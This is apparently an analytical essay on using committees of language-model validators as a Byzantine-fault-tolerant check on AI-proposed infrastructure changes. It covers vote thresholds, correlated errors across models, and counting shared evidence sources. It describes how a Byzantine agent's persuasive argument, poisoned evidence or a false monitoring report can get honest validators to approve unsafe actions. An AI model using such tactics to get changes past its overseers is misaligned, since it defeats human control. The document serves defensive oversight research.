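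A verdict can also be wrong even when every formal check succeeds. In one test round of the protocol, with ten agents and f = 2, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". The two Byzantine agents also voted "support", which created a tie. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and its five votes were enough for a certificate. The researchers now require a lead of at least one vote, though they acknowledge that only a lead of more than f votes guarantees the honest agents' preferred verdict. Under the new rule, "support" would still win by five to four if one of the honest votes for "insufficient evidence" arrived late. A threshold of 7, the lowest that He and Yu's agreement condition allows here, would prevent both outcomes.

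*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) outlines a system that discards invalid proposals, then issues a certificate if independent verifiers confirm that the rest lead to equivalent outcomes. Even a perfect test of equivalence would establish only that the proposals agree. Those proposals might well be wrong if the same false evidence misled all the agents that made them.

### Budgets that nobody has measured

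*The Honest Quorum Problem* contains no measured values of e or u. Its one worked calculation covers 1,000 permission changes, and He and Yu state that the figures are synthetic. For a committee of seven with f = 1, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, which leaves 5 as the only possible threshold. They also lay out a plan for real measurements, which would include poisoned evidence, ambiguous policies and hidden instructions.

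That plan would need many test cases. If a committee stays within its budget on all 500 invalid proposals in a test, the true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million would take about three million proposals without a failure. A few hundred examples can't justify such a claim, as He and Yu themselves warn.

The sample calculation also doesn't estimate e the way it is defined. For a whole workload, the definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the committee stay within e on every invalid proposal. The calculation estimates how often the committee exceeds e on one proposal. Suppose the committee independently has a 1% chance of exceeding e on each of 500 invalid proposals. Each proposal meets a 5% target, but the probability that the committee stays within e on all 500 is less than 1%. The stricter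 requirement is the relevant one when an adversary can choose the proposal.

Results in *SoK* indicate roughly how large e might be. Three small models (Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B) judged 72 answers that human raters had scored below an acceptable level of helpfulness. All three approved 13 of them, or 18%. At δ = 5%, e would therefore be 3, the whole committee, and no threshold would work even without a Byzantine member. Under a majority rule, the committee approved 34 of the 72. Helpfulness is partly a matter of taste and stronger models might do better, but nobody was trying to mislead these evaluators.

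He and Yu are also developing a system, described in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, that sends each proposed change to a panel of different models with roles such as security auditor or database administrator. The system weights their votes by past reliability rather than the models' own confidence, and it requires more support for riskier changes. Some roles have a veto, which can stop a mistake that the majority missed but would also let one Byzantine member in such a role block every change. He and Yu report that, on 500 scenarios they based on real infrastructure tasks, the panel reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%. This result excludes ambiguous scenarios, where a persuasive attacker would probably have the most room to argue. Readers also can't work out from the panel's overall failure rate how many honest validators endorsed each unsafe change.

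A committee without measured budgets is in much the same position as one whose calibration has expired. For expired calibration, He and Yu recommend referring the request to humans or using a very high threshold, such as q = N − f. With ten validators and f = 1, a proposal would then need nine votes. An attacker would have to persuade eight of the nine honest validators to get an invalid change approved, but a single mistaken rejection would block a valid one if the Byzantine validator withheld its vote.

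## Committees built from the same or similar models

A single message may be enough to persuade eight of nine honest validators if all nine run the same model. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they respond to the same prompt with the same probabilities. If an argument persuades one copy 95% of the time, it persuades each of the others at the same rate, and at least eight of the nine will approve the proposal in about 93% of cases.

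This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several agents fail in the same way. It can happen even when the agents don't share weights. Models from different companies may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages. A prompt that tells every validator to favour quick repairs may make them all accept a repair too readily when it is described as urgent. Validators may also read the same false document or query the same broken monitoring tool.

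### What the one-third bound says about colluding nodes

The classical theorem does not assume independent faults, so correlated faults alone do not make it fail for these committees. He and Yu wrongly write in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, from June 2026, that Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". They correct this a month later in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, where they write that Byzantine nodes may collude and that the model assumes no independence. They repeat the correction in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026).

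The later papers are right, because the traitors among the Byzantine generals may plan everything together, and the proofs limit only their number. A suitable protocol for ten nodes tolerates three Byzantine nodes even if one person controls all three.

Independence matters when a designer argues that more than f faults are unlikely. Suppose f is 3 and each of ten nodes fails independently 1% of the time. More than three then fail together about once in 500,000 cases. If the nodes all run the same program, and a bug disables that program 1% of the time, all ten fail together once in 100 cases. The theorem is still true, but its condition that at most f nodes are faulty is broken 5,000 times as often. Castro and Liskov's assumption that nodes fail independently supports the argument that more than f faults are unlikely, while their proof of agreement needs only the limit of f faulty replicas.

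### Why more copies stop helping

If seven voters each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 0.27% of cases. If a shared cause misleads all seven in 5% of cases, and they err independently in the rest just often enough to keep each voter's overall error rate at 10%, the majority is wrong in 5.02% of cases, about 18 times as often. Testing the voters one at a time would not distinguish the two committees.

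| Voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.00% |

More voters remove the independent errors, but the shared 5% remains. He and Yu state this as a theorem about replicated models. Let G be a group of honest validators running the same model, and let C be an event in which they all endorse the same invalid proposal. If the votes of G are enough for approval, then

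P(the committee approves an invalid proposal) ≥ P(C).

The proof is that the committee approves an invalid proposal whenever C happens, so such an approval is at least as likely as C. Adding copies to G does not make C less likely.

The theorem applies only if the copies can decide the vote by themselves, so a designer can avoid it by running fewer validators on each model. Suppose eight validators run on four models, two on each, one validator is Byzantine, and approval takes five votes. If one model misjudges a harmful proposal, the proposal gets at most three votes, two from that model and one from the Byzantine validator. If one model wrongly rejects a good proposal and the Byzantine validator withholds its vote, the five remaining votes can still approve it. But if two models make the same mistake, a harmful proposal can pass. How well this arrangement works depends on how often different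 models make the same mistake.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Software engineers faced this question with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task in the hope that their mistakes will rarely coincide. Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) and found that separately written versions can fail together. The researchers He and Yu attribute such failures to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

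Difficult inputs can cause programs to fail together even if the programs have nothing else in common. Suppose two programs each err on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and a tenth of all inputs are hard. Each program errs on 5.9% of inputs overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.35% of inputs. Instead, both are wrong on 2.5%, about seven times as many, because their errors cluster on the hard inputs. A persuasive false argument has a similar effect on language models, except that an attacker can make the hard inputs as common as it likes.

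Language models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, according to two 2025 studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). Tieman and Markou examined 38 models, which form 703 pairs, to see whether one can predict which pairs will fail together.

To measure how different two models are, Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 in all, and ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program. If two texts joined together compress to little more than the size of one, they share many patterns. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to remove the part of the difference that comes from how often each character appears, leaving the part that reflects how the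 models order their text.

They measured shared failure on ten benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. Among pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer and corrected this rate for chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always give the same wrong answer when either is wrong.

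The average score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the fifth of pairs with the most different patterns. If two models were expected to give the same wrong answer 5% of the time by chance, these scores would mean they did so 21% and 13% of the time. Choosing models with different patterns might therefore remove much of the excess, but even the least similar models shared more errors than expected by chance.

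The relationship is fairly weak for individual pairs. After Tieman and Markou accounted for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference and shared failure averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them the interval included zero. Similarity of meaning alone was not a useful guide, with scores of 0.141 for pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A designer who picks models because their answers seem different may therefore gain little.

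These scores don't directly give a committee's failure rate. The chance correction subtracts the effect of wrong answers that are popular in general, but those answers can mislead a committee too. Mistaken voters may split their votes on a question with many possible answers, whereas they all choose the same side in a vote to approve or reject. Tieman and Markou compared only pairs of models and did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable. Nobody was trying to mislead the models, so the study measures shared ordinary mistakes, and models that share few of those might still be persuaded by the same misleading argument.

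### Choosing validators whose errors differ

Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's system for approving infrastructure changes, tries to assemble panels whose members rarely fail on the same proposals. It uses test cases with known answers to estimate the correlation between each pair of validators' errors. It then adds validators to the panel one at a time, accepting each only if its correlation with every existing member is below a limit. The limit is stricter for riskier changes. The system treats copies of one model as highly correlated unless there is evidence to the contrary.

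The overlap in models' mistakes needs to be measured for every kind of task, since two models may make different mistakes about databases but the same ones about access rights. The measurements are no longer valid when a model or prompt changes.

Even accurate pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three validators judge 1,000 unsafe changes. Each wrongly approves 100, and any two of them share exactly 40 of these errors. The table shows two error patterns that fit these numbers.

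| How the shared errors fall | Two of three votes needed | All three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All three validators err on the same 40 changes | 40 unsafe approvals | 40 unsafe approvals |
| Each pair errs together on a different 40 changes | 120 unsafe approvals | 0 unsafe approvals |

The correlation is 0.33 for every pair in both rows, yet which panel is safer depends on the voting rule. He and Yu acknowledge that correlations between pairs can miss failures involving three or more models, and recommend also testing for joint failures.

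He and Yu ran each of their 120 unsafe test scenarios five times, so the panel's 0.3% rate of unsafe approvals is about two of 600 runs. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%, slightly more than the single validator's 18.5%, so the extra copies brought no benefit. But the copied model was small and fast, while the diverse panels could also draw on two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger models rather than diversity.

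The test also suggests that shared prompts matter. When He and Yu replaced the validators' specialised roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. They describe this comparison as preliminary.

A separate calculation resampled the validators' votes to simulate different levels of correlation. The panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. An error in the estimated correlation could therefore greatly change the expected rate of unsafe approvals. The estimates came from a calibration set of 100 scenarios in three domains, of which only 30 were unsafe. With about ten unsafe cases per domain, one can learn very little about which validators wrongly approve the same changes.

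A more basic limitation is that the validators all read the same evidence. He and Yu labelled each scenario safe or unsafe assuming that the supplied description of the system was true, so the test doesn't show what a diverse panel would do with a false one.

### Counting sources instead of voters

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (September 2026), He and Yu study shared evidence by tracing each voter's evidence back to its original sources. They use the term "epistemic fault domain" for the set of voters that a single fault can reach. They then calculate the "structural epistemic cut", which is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough voters to approve a decision. A higher cut is better, but the cut can't exceed the number of votes needed, because each voter may also make a private mistake.

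| Voters | Votes needed | Sources of evidence | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | One source for all five | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | One source for three voters, separate sources for the other two | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | As above, with two more voters who have separate sources | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | As above | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | A separate source for every voter | 3 |

The third row illustrates the paper's theorem that adding voters can't raise the cut if the number of votes needed stays the same. The three voters who share a source can still approve the decision by themselves. Raising the threshold to four prevents this, but it also makes valid decisions easier to block.

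Calculating the cut requires a complete and accurate record of where each voter's evidence came from, but no error rates. If two voters query different services that read the same database, the cut for a unanimous vote appears to be 2 but is really 1. He and Yu's controller checks the record after the vote and refuses a change if the cut is too low. It treats unknown sources as shared, but a forged record or an overlooked common source would still make the committee look safer than it is.

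The researchers simulated panels of three voters in which one source of evidence was false. The table shows how often the panels approved an unsafe action.

| Panel | Two of three votes needed | All three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

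These figures come from a simulation that used no language models, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that separate sources matter more than different models. The simulation gave each voter a fixed chance of being misled by a false source, about 94% for a false observation. With three such voters, at least two err in 99% of cases, whatever model labels they carry. The simulation also left out weaknesses that all copies of a model share. He and Yu point out that if the list of possible faults included these, the cut for the third panel would fall to 1.

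Still, models from different vendors may fail together when they read the same false document. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring report lists the copy as unused, although three queries are running on it. Approving the deletion is reasonable given the report, and a more capable model may well do the same. Unlike a bad argument, which has a flaw that some models may notice, a plausible false measurement may contain no visible flaw. A voter can catch the error only by distrusting the report or checking another source, such as the network traffic or the database's own status page.

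He and Yu wrote 120 tasks of this kind, 80 of them unsafe, each with three separate packages of evidence. In the unsafe tasks, one package is false and either of the other two is enough to reach the right answer. They published the tasks for others to run and reported no results from real models.

The same way of counting applies to debates. When every agent reads every message before voting, each message is a source that reaches all the voters, so one Byzantine agent's argument gives a cut of 1, however large the group. The cut does not measure how many agents the argument convinces, and that number varied widely in the debate experiments. If the agents vote before reading one another's messages, the argument cannot influence the vote, but the honest agents also cannot correct each other before voting.
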